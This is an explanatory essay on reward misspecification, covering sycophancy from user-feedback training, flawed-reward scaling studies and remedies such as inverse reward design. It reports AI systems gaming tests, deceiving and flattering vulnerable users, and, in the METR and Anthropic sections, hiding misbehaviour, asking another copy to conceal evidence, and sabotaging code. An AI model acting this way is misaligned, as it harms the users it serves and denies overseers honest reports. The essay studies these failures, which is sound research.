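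Standard tests also missed the bad behaviour. Williams and colleagues ran existing tests for toxic language and for sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear. When 2% of users were vulnerable, the trained model scored no differently from the original. The tests didn't contain the cues that set off the behaviour, and only someone with access to the training conversations would have known which cues to include.

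The researchers also tried two remedies. They mixed examples of safe behaviour into the training data, up to 75% of the total. This did little to reduce the harmful replies but improved the model's scores on the standard tests, so the model looked safer than it was. They also had another language model remove harmful conversations before each round of training. This often helped, but in the booking task it stopped the model from lying and left it more inclined to talk people out of booking, which is harder to detect.

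The users were simulated, so the results depend on how the researchers made them behave. Williams and colleagues reply that their argument holds even if only a small minority of real users give this kind of feedback. They also cite another team's experiments, in which training on feedback from real annotators made models better at convincing people of wrong answers. Paid annotators should be harder to exploit than users, because a model usually has no information about the particular annotator who will judge it.

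*LLM Hypnosis* (2025) later reported that ordinary users can exploit the same process on purpose, because a small amount of malicious feedback is enough to make a model spread false information to others.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI describes what happened in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

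OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, including whether answers are correct, helpful and safe. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used its memory of earlier conversations and gave it more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

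Before the release, the company had three kinds of evidence about the model's behaviour:

- Its automatic tests generally looked good, but none of those it used to approve releases measured sycophancy.
- A small group of users tried the new version, and they seemed to like it.
- Some of its expert testers said that the model felt slightly off.

OpenAI followed the users' reactions and released the update. The updated chatbot flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April, the company had decided this was unacceptable. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and the next day began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In a shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

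The trial with a small group of users couldn't have caught this problem, because it relied on the same kind of reaction as the new reward signal. A model that had learned to win approval would do well in a test of approval, which left the expert testers as the only independent check.

The episode is the closest real-world counterpart to the experiments of Williams and colleagues, though the flattery was general and obvious, so people noticed it within days. It is weaker evidence about the cause, because OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and described no test that separated the thumbs-up signal from the other changes. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *gpt 4o sycophancy post mortem*, thought including thumbs-up data at all was risky, because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong.

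OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block its release even if trial users liked the model. It also said it would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction, but did not say how it would measure this.

### What flattery does to people

Rewarding a model for approval can do harm, because flattery can change how users deal with other people. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) tested the effect of flattery on people in conflict with someone. Participants who talked to a sycophantic model were less willing to take steps to repair the conflict than those who talked to a more balanced one. One possible reason is that the sycophantic model mentioned the other person and their point of view less often. Participants who talked to it also rated its answers more highly, trusted it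 more and were more likely to say they would use it again.

Training a model on these ratings would teach it to respond in ways that leave people's conflicts unrepaired. However, the study measured only what people said they would do, and some of them may have been right not to apologise.

Two studies from 2026 followed people for longer. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) randomly assigned 1,400 American adults to a sycophantic, challenging or neutral chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot discussed personal problems with it twelve times over three weeks, often something unwise they had done or were considering. The title is the main finding. Random assignment and repeated conversations make this better evidence of a lasting effect than any single conversation could be, although three weeks is still short.

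*Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for talking to artificial characters, and 439 of them answered again over about a year. Those who kept using the characters for companionship tended to have lower well-being, which the study links to spending less time with other people. But people may also turn to the characters more as they become lonelier, and the study can't establish which change came first. Most of the original group also didn't answer again, though the analysis tries to correct for this.

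### Are people's reactions so bad a guide?

Defenders of this kind of training can argue that people are usually good judges of what helps them, and that a company that overrules them may do worse. The first claim has a lot of support. Twitter's users slightly preferred the ranked feed overall, and their likes and reposts matched their values. OpenAI still considers a thumbs-down a useful sign that something has gone wrong. In the shop experiment, customers' immediate ratings were a fair guide to their results as long as the chatbot told the truth. The ratings stopped being informative only for the chatbot that had learned to raise them, as Goodhart's law would suggest.

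The worry about paternalism is also reasonable. Kleinberg and colleagues count only the preferences people hold on reflection, but a platform has to guess what those are, and someone who spends an evening on silly videos may be content with that the next day. In their analogy of a host serving chips and salad, they conclude that the host should refill the salad more readily, not that he should ban chips.

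A system that acts for people's own good can be dangerous as well. When Williams and colleagues had their trained model write out its reasoning before replying, it nearly always justified its harmful replies by appealing to the user's well-being, and it was often willing to deceive users for their supposed benefit. (Written reasoning of this kind may not reflect what actually produces a reply.)

Asking people again after they have seen the consequences is less paternalistic than overruling them, because they still make the judgement themselves. But it helps only if the consequences become visible. A customer soon finds out that a television doesn't have 8K resolution. If a chatbot tells someone not to apologise to a friend, they may never learn that the friend would have forgiven them, and could give the advice the same thumbs-up a year later.

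## Do more capable agents fare worse under a flawed reward?

A more capable agent might cope better with a flawed reward because it understands what its designers meant. It might also do worse, because it is better at finding the cases where the proxy and the outcome part. (The forager that compared more foods was likelier to find the sweet one with no nutrition.)

An agent can understand what its designers meant and still exploit a flawed reward. That understanding changes its behaviour only if something leads the agent to act on it, and training on a flawed reward reinforces whatever behaviour scores well. Capability also covers several things, such as model size, training length, precision of action and quality of information, and these may have different effects.

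### Larger agents and sudden changes

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents on nine proxy rewards and scored them on a separate true reward. They used simulations of road traffic, a city's response to COVID-19 and insulin treatment for diabetes, and the video game Riverraid. In each simulation, the largest networks had 100 to 10,000 times as many parameters (adjustable numbers) as the smallest.

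| Simulation | Flaw in the proxy | True reward fell as agents grew | Sudden change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalised acceleration too little | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalised lane changes too little | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Used average speed instead of commuting time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Measured speed only near a merge | Yes | Yes |
| COVID-19 | Gave health too little weight | No | No |
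| COVID-19 | Left out political cost | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Gave smooth movement too little weight | No | No |
| Riverraid | Rewarded survival without shooting instead of game score | No | No |
| Diabetes | Used health risk instead of cost | Yes | No |

In one of the traffic simulations, the agent controlled cars that were trying to join a busy road, and its reward was the average speed of all the cars. Smaller agents merged their cars, which slowed the other traffic slightly, while larger agents stopped theirs and never merged.

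A made-up example shows why this scored well. Suppose 20 cars each have 10 kilometres to go. If one of them merges and everyone slows to 50 km/h, the average speed is 50 km/h and the average journey takes 12 minutes. If that car waits while the other 19 drive at 60 km/h, the average speed rises to 57 km/h. But if it waits two hours, the average journey also rises, to 16 minutes.

The switch from merging to stopping came abruptly at a certain agent size, so extending the trend from smaller agents would not have predicted it. The correlation between the two rewards was little warning either. In most of the simulations, it was lower after training than at the start but still high, and it was negative only when average speed replaced commuting time at the merge.

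Other kinds of capability had similar effects. In the traffic simulation, finer control over acceleration left the proxy reward about the same but lowered the true reward. In the COVID-19 simulation, more testing gave the agent better information about infections, and the true reward fell slightly. In Riverraid, a proxy that gave smooth movement too little weight did no harm as agents got larger, but longer training on it first raised the true reward and then lowered it.

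Capability helped with the other Riverraid proxy. Larger agents steered better and survived longer, so they passed more checkpoints and earned a higher game score, even though the proxy discouraged shooting. Surviving longer helped agents score on both rewards, although some found a bug that let them survive without playing.

In two of the five cases, it is debatable whether the larger agents did worse. In the COVID-19 simulation, they imposed restrictions earlier, which kept both hospital use and the average level of restrictions low. Pan and colleagues counted this as a failure because strict rules are unpopular when few people seem ill. In the diabetes simulation, the larger agents lowered the patient's risk but used more insulin, which made the treatment more expensive overall, though a wealthy patient might still prefer it. In both cases, the larger agents served the stated aim better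 but did worse on something the proxy had left out.

We also can't learn much from the experiments about the effect of understanding people. The agents started with no knowledge of people and learned only from their simulations, so a larger agent understood no better than a smaller one why anyone would want to merge.

### A formula for the rise and fall

Language models learn from human writing before they are trained on a reward, so they could in principle understand what people want. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured how such models respond to a flawed reward. Using human judges would have been too expensive, so they treated a large reward model's scores as the true reward. They trained smaller reward models on up to 90,000 of the large model's judgements to serve as proxies.

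They tested two ways of using a proxy. In one, the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks the best. In the other, the language model learns from the proxy's scores by reinforcement learning. To measure how far the resulting policy had moved from the starting policy, they used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two policies give every answer the same probability and grows as they differ. If d is the square root of that divergence, the gain in true reward follows these formulas:

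picking the best of n answers: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α reflects how quickly the true reward rises early on, and β how strongly over-optimisation pulls it back down. For the first method, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, so we can work out d from the number of answers. If α is 1, the formula gives:

| Distance (d) | Answers compared (n) | Gain in true reward if β = 0.25 | Gain in true reward if β = 0.125 |
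|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 6 | 0.75 | 0.875 |
| 2 | about 147 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 3 | about 22,000 | 0.75 | 1.875 |
| 4 | about 24 million | 0 | 2 |

The peak is at d = α/(2β), where the gain is α²/(4β). Halving β therefore doubles both the peak's height and its distance from the start. Gao and colleagues settled on this formula using up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

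They found that β shrank smoothly as the proxy reward model grew from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. Larger reward models were more accurate, so the language model could optimise against them for longer before the true reward fell. More training data also helped, though reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance.

Increasing the size of the language model made much less difference. A model with 6 billion parameters started with better answers than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from training. But the true reward peaked at almost the same distance for both, and the gap between the proxy and true scores was almost the same. This counts against the idea that a more capable agent always exploits a flawed reward more, though two sizes are too few to establish a trend. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to manipulate a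 reward model deliberately, and warned that the formulas might fail for models that could.

Later work has extended these results but not settled the question. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model. In that study, smaller models relied more on simple features such as answer length, which gives some support to the view that capable models are less easily misled. According to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), the 2022 experiments produced no explicit law for the effect of the amount of preference data, and researchers are still seeking accurate laws.

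### When passing the test is the proxy

Coding is a more direct test of whether understanding helps, because recent language models have read a great deal about what programmers want, but their reward usually depends on automatic tests. METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems, encountered the difference between what programmers want and what tests reward when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the model completes half the time. It counts a model as cheating if it exploits bugs in the testing environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so often that its result depended mainly on how METR scored those attempts:

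| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR considers none of these figures robust. Leaving out the cheating removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, of which there were already few. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* notes that only 5 of the 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more. METR's usual method of counting cheating as failure can also understate ability, because a model gets no credit for a task it cheated on but could have done honestly.

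METR gave no percentage for the cheating, but it detected a higher rate than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic setup. Greater capability is unlikely to be the whole explanation. METR doesn't think the model is far ahead of its rivals, and Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* puts the 11.3-hour result roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Models with similar measured ability can apparently cheat at quite different rates, perhaps because their developers trained them differently. METR says the wording of the instructions can also change the rate.

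How often a model cheats also depends on the kind of task, so a single cheating rate is hard to interpret without knowing which tasks it came from. In June 2025, METR reported that OpenAI's o3 model had cheated in about 30% of attempts at one set of research tasks but in under 1% of attempts at a larger set of software tasks. One possible reason is that the model could see how METR would score the research tasks.

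When recent models cheat, they often seem to know what people want from them, as the optimistic view predicts, but knowing it doesn't reliably stop them from pursuing the score. When asked, o3 disavowed the strategies it had used to cheat. GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes concealed its misbehaviour, and one of the incidents OpenAI shared with METR involved an attempt to get another copy of the model to hide evidence.

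Fewer detected cases in a later model would be hard to interpret. METR found it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly enough for OpenAI to notice, and said it might worry more about a model that showed much less of this, because such a model might have learned to avoid detection. (OpenAI had to approve METR's account before publication, but METR says the review did not change its conclusions.)

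### What else a model learns from cheating

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), researchers at Anthropic found that a model can learn much more from a flawed reward than cheating on coding tests, which might do limited harm on its own. They gave a language model documents or instructions describing ways to cheat, then trained it on some of the company's real coding tasks where cheating would earn reward.

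As expected, the model learned to cheat. It also began to fake good intentions, cooperate with malicious users and try to sabotage code, including code for the study itself. The training had not rewarded these other behaviors. Further safety training with ordinary conversations made it behave well in conversation, but it still misbehaved as an agent on longer tasks.

Changing the instructions during training was more effective. When the researchers presented cheating as acceptable, the model still learned to cheat but did not develop the other bad behaviour. One explanation is that the model had learned from human writing that people who break one rule tend to break others. Learning to cheat would then also teach it to act like someone who ignores instructions, but only if the instructions didn't allow cheating.

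A traffic agent that wasn't trained on text can't make this kind of connection. So a model's understanding of people may sometimes make a flawed reward more harmful, by spreading its effects to behaviour the reward didn't apply to. However, the researchers supplied the knowledge of how to cheat and chose tasks where cheating would work. Their study shows that the effects can spread this way, but not how often they do in ordinary training.

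### Can a fixed objective be safe for a very capable agent?

The agents in these experiments could do only limited damage. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (March 2026), Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy consider an agent that knows its environment well and can find the best way to raise its reward. They argue that such an agent will tend to cause a catastrophe if its designer fixes the reward in advance and the reward depends only on outcomes.

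These rewards are attractive because a designer can reward a cure for cancer without knowing how to find one, but they also leave the agent free to use methods the designer never considered. In one of the paper's examples, a coding agent runs the software for an energy grid and is rewarded for reducing outages and passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are automatic protective shutdowns. A very capable agent could weaken that protection and alter the tests, which would increase its reward but also the risk of a major blackout.

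An incompetent agent would be safer than a capable one under a flawed reward. A robot with an untrained network will probably just fall over. A superintelligent robot with an arbitrary reward might rearrange the world to get that reward, and almost none of the possible arrangements would suit people.

The main theorem gives the least information that a proxy must carry about the true reward if the average result is to stay above a safety threshold:

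information ≥ (1/p) × D(v, u)

The terms have these meanings:

- v is the safety threshold, the lowest average true reward that the designer would accept.
- u is roughly the average true reward from pursuing a goal unrelated to the designer's wishes, with an allowance for variation.
- D(v, u) measures how easily one could tell a coin that lands heads with probability v from one that lands heads with probability u.
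- p is the chance that a capable agent could bring about a particular outcome if it tried, averaged over the environments it might face. The theorem uses the outcome for which this chance is highest.

When v is 0.5 and u is 0.001, D is about 4 bits. If p is one in a million, the proxy must carry at least 4 million bits, or half a megabyte, which is a small file. The bound becomes prohibitive only with much more extreme values.

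Marklund and his co-authors think the real numbers are that extreme. They suggest that describing a single outcome for a coding agent, with all its future requests, data and logs, might take terabytes. Most outcomes would prove unattainable, so the designer might have to list millions or billions of safe ones. This informal part of the argument may overstate the difficulty, because identifying a safe outcome takes fewer bits when safe outcomes are common. If one outcome in a thousand were safe, about 10 bits would be enough to identify one, however long its full description.

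The theorem also assumes that the true reward of one outcome reveals nothing about the reward of any other. This excludes most of what we mean by understanding people, which involves inferring from a few examples what they would want in other situations. A second theorem allows the agent to generalise perfectly within groups of outcomes but not between them. The required information can still be enormous if similar outcomes tend to be attainable or unattainable together. The paper leaves other kinds of generalisation to future work.

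Another assumption is that the proxy stays fixed while the agent learns about the world. A separate complication is that developers usually stop training current systems early and then deploy them without further learning. Such systems don't explicitly maximise a reward once deployed, and the paper does not establish when they are safe.

The researchers also proved a more encouraging result, which they call Goldilocks' law. However little information a designer can provide, some proxy and some level of optimisation pressure will let an agent do better than one that knows nothing, provided some policies that look equally good in advance differ in value. So a more limited agent can be useful even under the assumptions that make a very capable one dangerous.

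### How bad is catastrophic?

The argument depends on a definition of catastrophe, and Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) have since proposed a new one in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*. An early version of the previous paper based its definition on what a highly competent agent with an unrelated goal would achieve. They now consider that definition problematic because it depends on facts about the environment that are far from obvious.

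The new definition uses two reference points. Baseline value, B, is the expected result if nobody deploys the agent. Orthogonal value, O, is the expected result if the world follows a course unrelated to what people want, which they define as the one with the simplest description in a programming language. An agent's performance, V, is catastrophic to degree h, a number from 0 to 1, if:

V ≤ B − h(B − O)

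In the game Minecraft, for example, a player may spend months building a city out of blocks. The baseline is the city with the player's future improvements. A course unrelated to the player's wishes might fill the world with random blocks or empty air, destroying the city. That is still better than the worst case, which for a player with a phobia might be a city of giant spider-shaped buildings. The definition is meant for agents that destroy what people value while pursuing something else, and such agents have no particular reason to build the spiders.

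Marklund and colleagues also calculate the two values for a small simulated grid. The baseline is about 7.8, of which 4.1 comes from the good state that people have already reached and 3.7 from the improvements they would make without the agent. The orthogonal value is 0. An agent with an expected result of 3.9 would be catastrophic to degree 0.5, because it would undo half the benefit.

The scale distinguishes a robot that breaks a vase from one that destroys a city, but it doesn't measure how likely a capable agent is to do either. It also uses expected results, which can hide a small chance of disaster. Suppose one agent has a 90% chance of changing nothing and a 10% chance of reducing the value to zero, while another is certain to reduce the baseline value by a tenth. Both have an expected result of 7.02 and are catastrophic to degree 0.1, though many designers would consider the first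 far more dangerous.

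## How can a misleading reward be recognised and corrected?

An agent that treats its reward signal as evidence about what its designer wants can be careful wherever that evidence is weak. It would have no reason to question a high reward if it treated the signal as the goal. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) turned the idea of treating reward as evidence into a method.

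### A reward written for somewhere else

In their example, an engineer called Alice wants a robot to drive to a target across grass and dirt. She writes a reward for getting there quickly and staying off the grass. She doesn't think of lava, so her reward doesn't penalise it, and a robot that follows the reward literally will drive straight through it.

Inverse reward design starts from the assumption that Alice's reward leads to good behaviour in the environment she wrote it for. More exactly, the chance that she would write a particular proxy is proportional to:

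exp(β × U)

Here U is the true reward that an agent following the proxy would earn on average in the training environment, and β reflects how good we assume Alice is at designing rewards. The robot then works backwards from the proxy to estimate how likely each possible true reward is.

The training environment has no lava, so a true reward that penalises lava and one that ignores it both fit Alice's proxy equally well. The robot can therefore tell that the proxy is no guide to lava, although it is a good guide to grass. Suppose the robot considers three values for crossing lava equally likely. The direct route, which crosses it once, is otherwise worth 4, and the detour is worth 2:

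| Value of crossing lava | Direct route | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | −6 | 2 |
| 0 | 4 | 2 |
| 10 | 14 | 2 |
| Average | 4 | 2 |
| Worst case | −6 | 2 |

A robot that maximised average reward would still cross the lava, because the average doesn't reflect the uncertainty. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore had their robot take the detour, the route with the best worst case.

"Inverse Reward Design" tests a method that treats the stated reward as evidence of what the designer wanted. The tests used simulated maps with no lava in training and 5% lava afterwards. Robots that used the method entered lava less often than robots that took the reward literally. The method also helped when two sensors agreed in training but disagreed about lava, because one registered it as grass and the other as the target. Robots using the method went to a target that both sensors identified.

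In a harder version, the robot had no lava detector and saw each square only as a list of 50 numbers. It still avoided lava when Alice's reward was based directly on those numbers. All the robots did worse when a program first classified each square as grass, dirt or target, because the program sometimes misclassified lava as the target.

The method makes the robot miss some good opportunities. It would have avoided the unfamiliar squares even if they had held gold. In one version, a robot that was very unsure about its reward tended to stay where it was. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that asking the designer about unfamiliar cases will be important.

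Inverse reward design also requires information about which environment the designer had in mind, and a list of possible true rewards that includes something close to the right one. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) extends the method to combine separate rewards, each written for a different training environment, into one estimate of the true reward. But inverse reward design addresses changed circumstances, not rewards that were wrong from the start. In a study by Booth and colleagues, about half of the experts wrote a reward whose optimal policy failed at the intended task, and the method would treat such a reward as good evidence of the true one.

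### Errors an agent can't find alone

The robot could distrust its reward for lava because it knew that lava was new. An agent without such information may be unable to tell a misleading reward from a correct one.

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* gives the example of a household robot that gets the maximum reward in the shower because water short-circuits its sensor. The robot can't tell from its rewards alone whether the faulty reward is the one it gets in the shower or the one it gets for baking cakes.

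The paper's proof pairs each possible world with a mirror image. If true rewards lie between 0 and 1, a true reward of 0.9 becomes 0.1 in the mirror world, and the errors in the signal change so that the agent observes the same numbers. The agent therefore behaves identically in both worlds. If it earns 90 out of a possible 100 in one, it earns 10 in the other. So when there is no limit on what the errors can be, no agent's worst-case loss can be less than half that of the worst agent.

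Limiting how many states give a false reward doesn't necessarily help. The paper also considers worlds where at most a few states do so, good states are common, and the agent can go anywhere and stay there. Even an agent that uses the signal only as evidence about the true reward will eventually settle on the state that looks best, and in one of the possible worlds that state's reward is false. With ten doubtful states, the agent could lose 0.9 per step compared with an agent that knew the truth. This is a worst case, and such agents may usually do better, but treating reward as evidence isn't enough by itself to protect them.

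The agent needs a way to learn about a state without being in it. For instance, a supervisor in the hallway could judge whether standing in the shower is useful. Suppose at most one of two rooms distorts what the agent observes, and from both rooms it observes that the first is worth 0 and the second is worth 1. The agent can trust these values because at least one of the rooms must be showing it the truth. In general, if up to q states distort what the agent observes, it needs to observe from either one state known to be safe or more than 2q states (five when q is 2), so that the majority must be right.

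This remedy works for faulty sensors because their errors depend on where the agent is. It doesn't help with a supervisor who makes the same mistake about the shower from every room. It also takes time, because the agent has to collect the extra observations and someone may have to supply them.

The paper also considers an agent that chooses at random among high-reward states instead of always taking the highest. Suppose 100 states appear to give high rewards, but 2 of those rewards are false, including the highest. An agent that takes the highest will be wrong, while one that picks at random has a 2% chance of being wrong. The agent that picks at random gives up the very best states, and the method helps only if good states greatly outnumber those with false rewards.

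### Pleasure as something like eyesight

De Font-Reaulx applies a similar idea to minds. When we look at a tree, a signal from the retina changes our estimate of how far away the tree is, but the estimate is about the tree, not the retina. He argues that biological reward signals similarly change our estimates of what he calls basic value, the quantity a mind is trying to maximise.

He offers this as an alternative to two other views. If the goal is the innate reward signal itself, then love and science are only means of producing more of it, and the best life would be spent pressing a button that produced it. If reward instead comes from reaching goals we have acquired, such as proving a theorem, we need to explain how we acquired those goals without already having something to aim at.

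On his account, temporal-difference learning finds the right values, at least in simple settings where the agent keeps a separate estimate for each state, if:

𝔼 [signal | s, a, s′] = u(s, a, s′)

Here a is the action that leads from state s to state s′, and u is the basic value gained in that step. Individual signals can be too high or too low, as long as they are right on average for each kind of step, not just across all steps.

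If basic value is healthy eating and the signal is sugar, the condition fails. As with saccharin, more experience leaves the estimate wrong.

De Font-Reaulx thinks reflection can correct such an estimate. Someone who wants a doughnut may want it less after reading that it has 600 calories. A manufactured reward is like an optical illusion, which we can discount once we know how it works. In both cases, the correction depends on information from outside the reward signal, as the robot's correction depends on the supervisor in the hallway.

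The theory explains how a mind could recognise a misleading reward, but it doesn't provide a way to find one. De Font-Reaulx defines basic value by its role in the mind, as whatever quantity regulates motivation. He says we could explain the psychology of a man who pursues holiness even if nothing in the world were holy. He treats it as a further question whether anything makes the man's estimates accurate.

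### Do trained agents pursue reward at all?

These proposals concern how an agent should interpret its reward, but Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that most trained agents won't pursue reward. Reward changes an agent by strengthening whatever led to the reward. If someone goes out for pizza with friends and enjoys it, the reward strengthens thoughts such as "the pizza shop is nearby", but it doesn't automatically create a desire for reward.

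His proposed test for whether an agent pursues reward is whether it would reliably rather get the reward without finishing the task than finish the task without the reward. Suppose a person trains a robot to put away litter by pressing a button each time it does so. The robot may learn that it could press the button itself. But if training has made it care about litter, it has a reason not to, because pressing the button would teach it to care about the button.

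Some textbook proofs show that a learner ends up with the policy that earns the most reward, but Turner points out that they rely on the learner trying everything often enough. For a person, that would include travelling across the world to try cocaine. In 2023 he added a note limiting his essay's claims to policy-gradient methods that don't use a model of the environment.

Critics reply that training will favour the pursuit of reward whenever reward and task differ, because an agent that aims at reward will score higher. They also argue that even a simple training method can produce an agent that keeps track of reward. Suppose a network chooses between two levers, only one of which gives a reward, and the rewarded lever changes from time to time. A network with no memory will learn to pull one lever and keep pulling it after the change, but one that can see its past rewards can learn to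 switch after a few failures, and can still do so after training has ended.

This shows that an agent can learn to use reward as information, but not that it would pass Turner's test, because in this game getting the reward is the task. We often can't tell from behaviour alone whether a model wants reward. A model that writes down the expected answers to a coding test may want a high score, or it may have picked up a habit that earned one.

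A flawed reward can do harm on either view. The boat in CoastRunners could learn to circle the lagoon without wanting points, because the points reinforced the circling. If Turner is right, designers have less reason to fear that an agent will seize control of its reward, but they still have to worry about what the agent learns from it.

If an agent's learned values can differ from its reward, a designer might try to stop the learning while the values are still good. *Reward Function Design* describes simple early stopping as too crude. Stopping only some kinds of learning might work better, but the result would then depend on the order in which the agent learned things. The essay also warns that if the reward depends only on what an observer can see, a penalty for lying is in practice a penalty for getting caught. It suggests studying rewards that depend partly on what the agent is thinking,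 as human social feelings do in its account.

### Staying close to familiar behaviour

A designer can also limit the damage without relying on the agent's understanding. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) begin by observing that people choose a proxy because it seems to work for some ordinary range of behaviour. In normal traffic, for example, a higher average speed goes with shorter journeys.

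"Correlated Proxies", by Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, defines a correlated proxy as a reward that correlates positively with the true reward over the situations and actions that come up under a reference policy, such as ordinary human driving. Reward hacking occurs when a policy trained on the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy. This definition ignores the tiny disagreements that made almost every proxy hackable in Skalse and colleagues' sense, and it lets the designer fall back on the reference policy.

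Their main theorem gives a lower limit on how much the true reward improves:

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

Each gain is the improvement over the reference policy, in standard deviations of that reward under the reference policy. χ² (chi-squared) measures how far the new policy has moved from the reference policy. We calculate it by dividing how often the new policy takes each action in each situation by how often the reference policy does, subtracting 1, and averaging the results over the new policy's behaviour. If drivers stop on the slip road 1% of the time and a new policy does so 10% of the time, with its other actions in the same proportions as before, χ² is about 0.8. If the new policy stops half the time, χ² is about 24.

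Suppose r is 0.8 and the new policy raises the proxy by one standard deviation:

| Distance from the reference policy (χ²) | Guaranteed change in true reward |
|---|---|
| 1 | +0.50 |
| 2.25 | +0.13 |
| 4 | −0.25 |

A given rise in the proxy is good evidence of improvement if the agent has changed its behaviour only a little, but much weaker evidence after a large change. The theorem doesn't apply if the new policy does something the reference policy never does.

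Chatbot developers already penalise a model for moving too far from its starting point, but they usually compare only the actions it takes. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that this comparison can fail over many steps. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy that gave slightly less insulin each time than the reference policy looked almost the same action by action, but the patient's blood sugar went far outside the healthy range. They therefore also compared how often each policy reached each situation.

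They tested both kinds of penalty in five environments. Three were versions of the traffic, COVID-19 and diabetes simulations that Pan and colleagues had used, although here the diabetes proxy put too much weight on the cost of insulin. In the chatbot test, a large reward model stood in for the true reward. In the last environment, a robot waters tomatoes but can also earn proxy reward by standing in a sprinkler, where every plant appears to be watered. These are the true rewards, where higher is better:

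| Environment | Reference policy | Proxy with no penalty | Penalty on actions | Penalty on situations and actions | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.29 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| COVID-19 | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.29 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Diabetes (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −74.8 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | Same as for actions | Not tested |
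| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.24 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Without a penalty, training on the proxy did harm in every environment. The penalty on situations and actions prevented this wherever it was tested, but the amount of improvement it allowed varied. In the traffic and diabetes simulations, it achieved about 85% of the improvement that came from training on the true reward. In the COVID-19 simulation it achieved only 11%, presumably because the best policy was very different from the reference policy. In the tomato world it beat training on the true reward, so training on the true reward can't have found the best policy there. For the chatbot, the penalty that developers normally use scored 16.81, so changing the formula made little difference.

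These results are somewhat optimistic, because the table shows the penalty strength that worked best for the true reward, and a designer who can't measure the true reward can't choose the strength this way. The theorem suggests a strength based on r, but estimating r also requires some trusted measurements of the true reward under the reference policy.

The method is best suited to proxies that fail at extremes or in unfamiliar situations. It wouldn't have helped in the heart trial if the reference policy had been to prescribe the drugs. The guarantee also covers only the average, so it could permit serious harm to a few people, like the vulnerable 2% of users in the experiments by Williams and colleagues.

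### Predicting the late outcome from several early ones

Sometimes a designer has records of past long-run outcomes. The economist Susan Athey and colleagues proposed using such records to combine many early measures into one forecast of the long-run outcome, called a surrogate index. *Long-Term Causal Inference with Imperfect Surrogates using Many Weak Experiments* (2023) explains that using more early measures makes it more plausible that together they capture the treatment's entire effect on the long-run outcome.

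The method has three steps:

1. Use the old records to learn how early measures predict the late outcome.
2. Run a new experiment and collect only the early measures.
3. Calculate the forecast for everyone in the experiment and compare the averages of the treated and untreated groups.

Suppose a streaming service finds in its records that each extra visit per week is associated with half a month more of subscription, and each complaint with two months less. A new design brings two extra weekly visits and one extra complaint per customer. Based on visits alone, the service would predict a gain of one month per customer, but an index that combines visits and complaints predicts a loss of one month.

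*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) sets out three assumptions behind the method. The first is that nothing hidden influences both who gets the treatment and how they do, which random assignment ensures. The second, called surrogacy, is that once we know the early measures, knowing whether someone got the treatment doesn't help us predict the late outcome. The third is that the early measures predict the late outcome in the same way in the experiment as in the old records.

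The surrogacy assumption failed badly in the heart trial. An index based only on extra heartbeats would have predicted fewer deaths, because the drugs caused harm in a way that didn't show up in the heartbeats. Adding more measures would have helped only if one of them had detected that harm.

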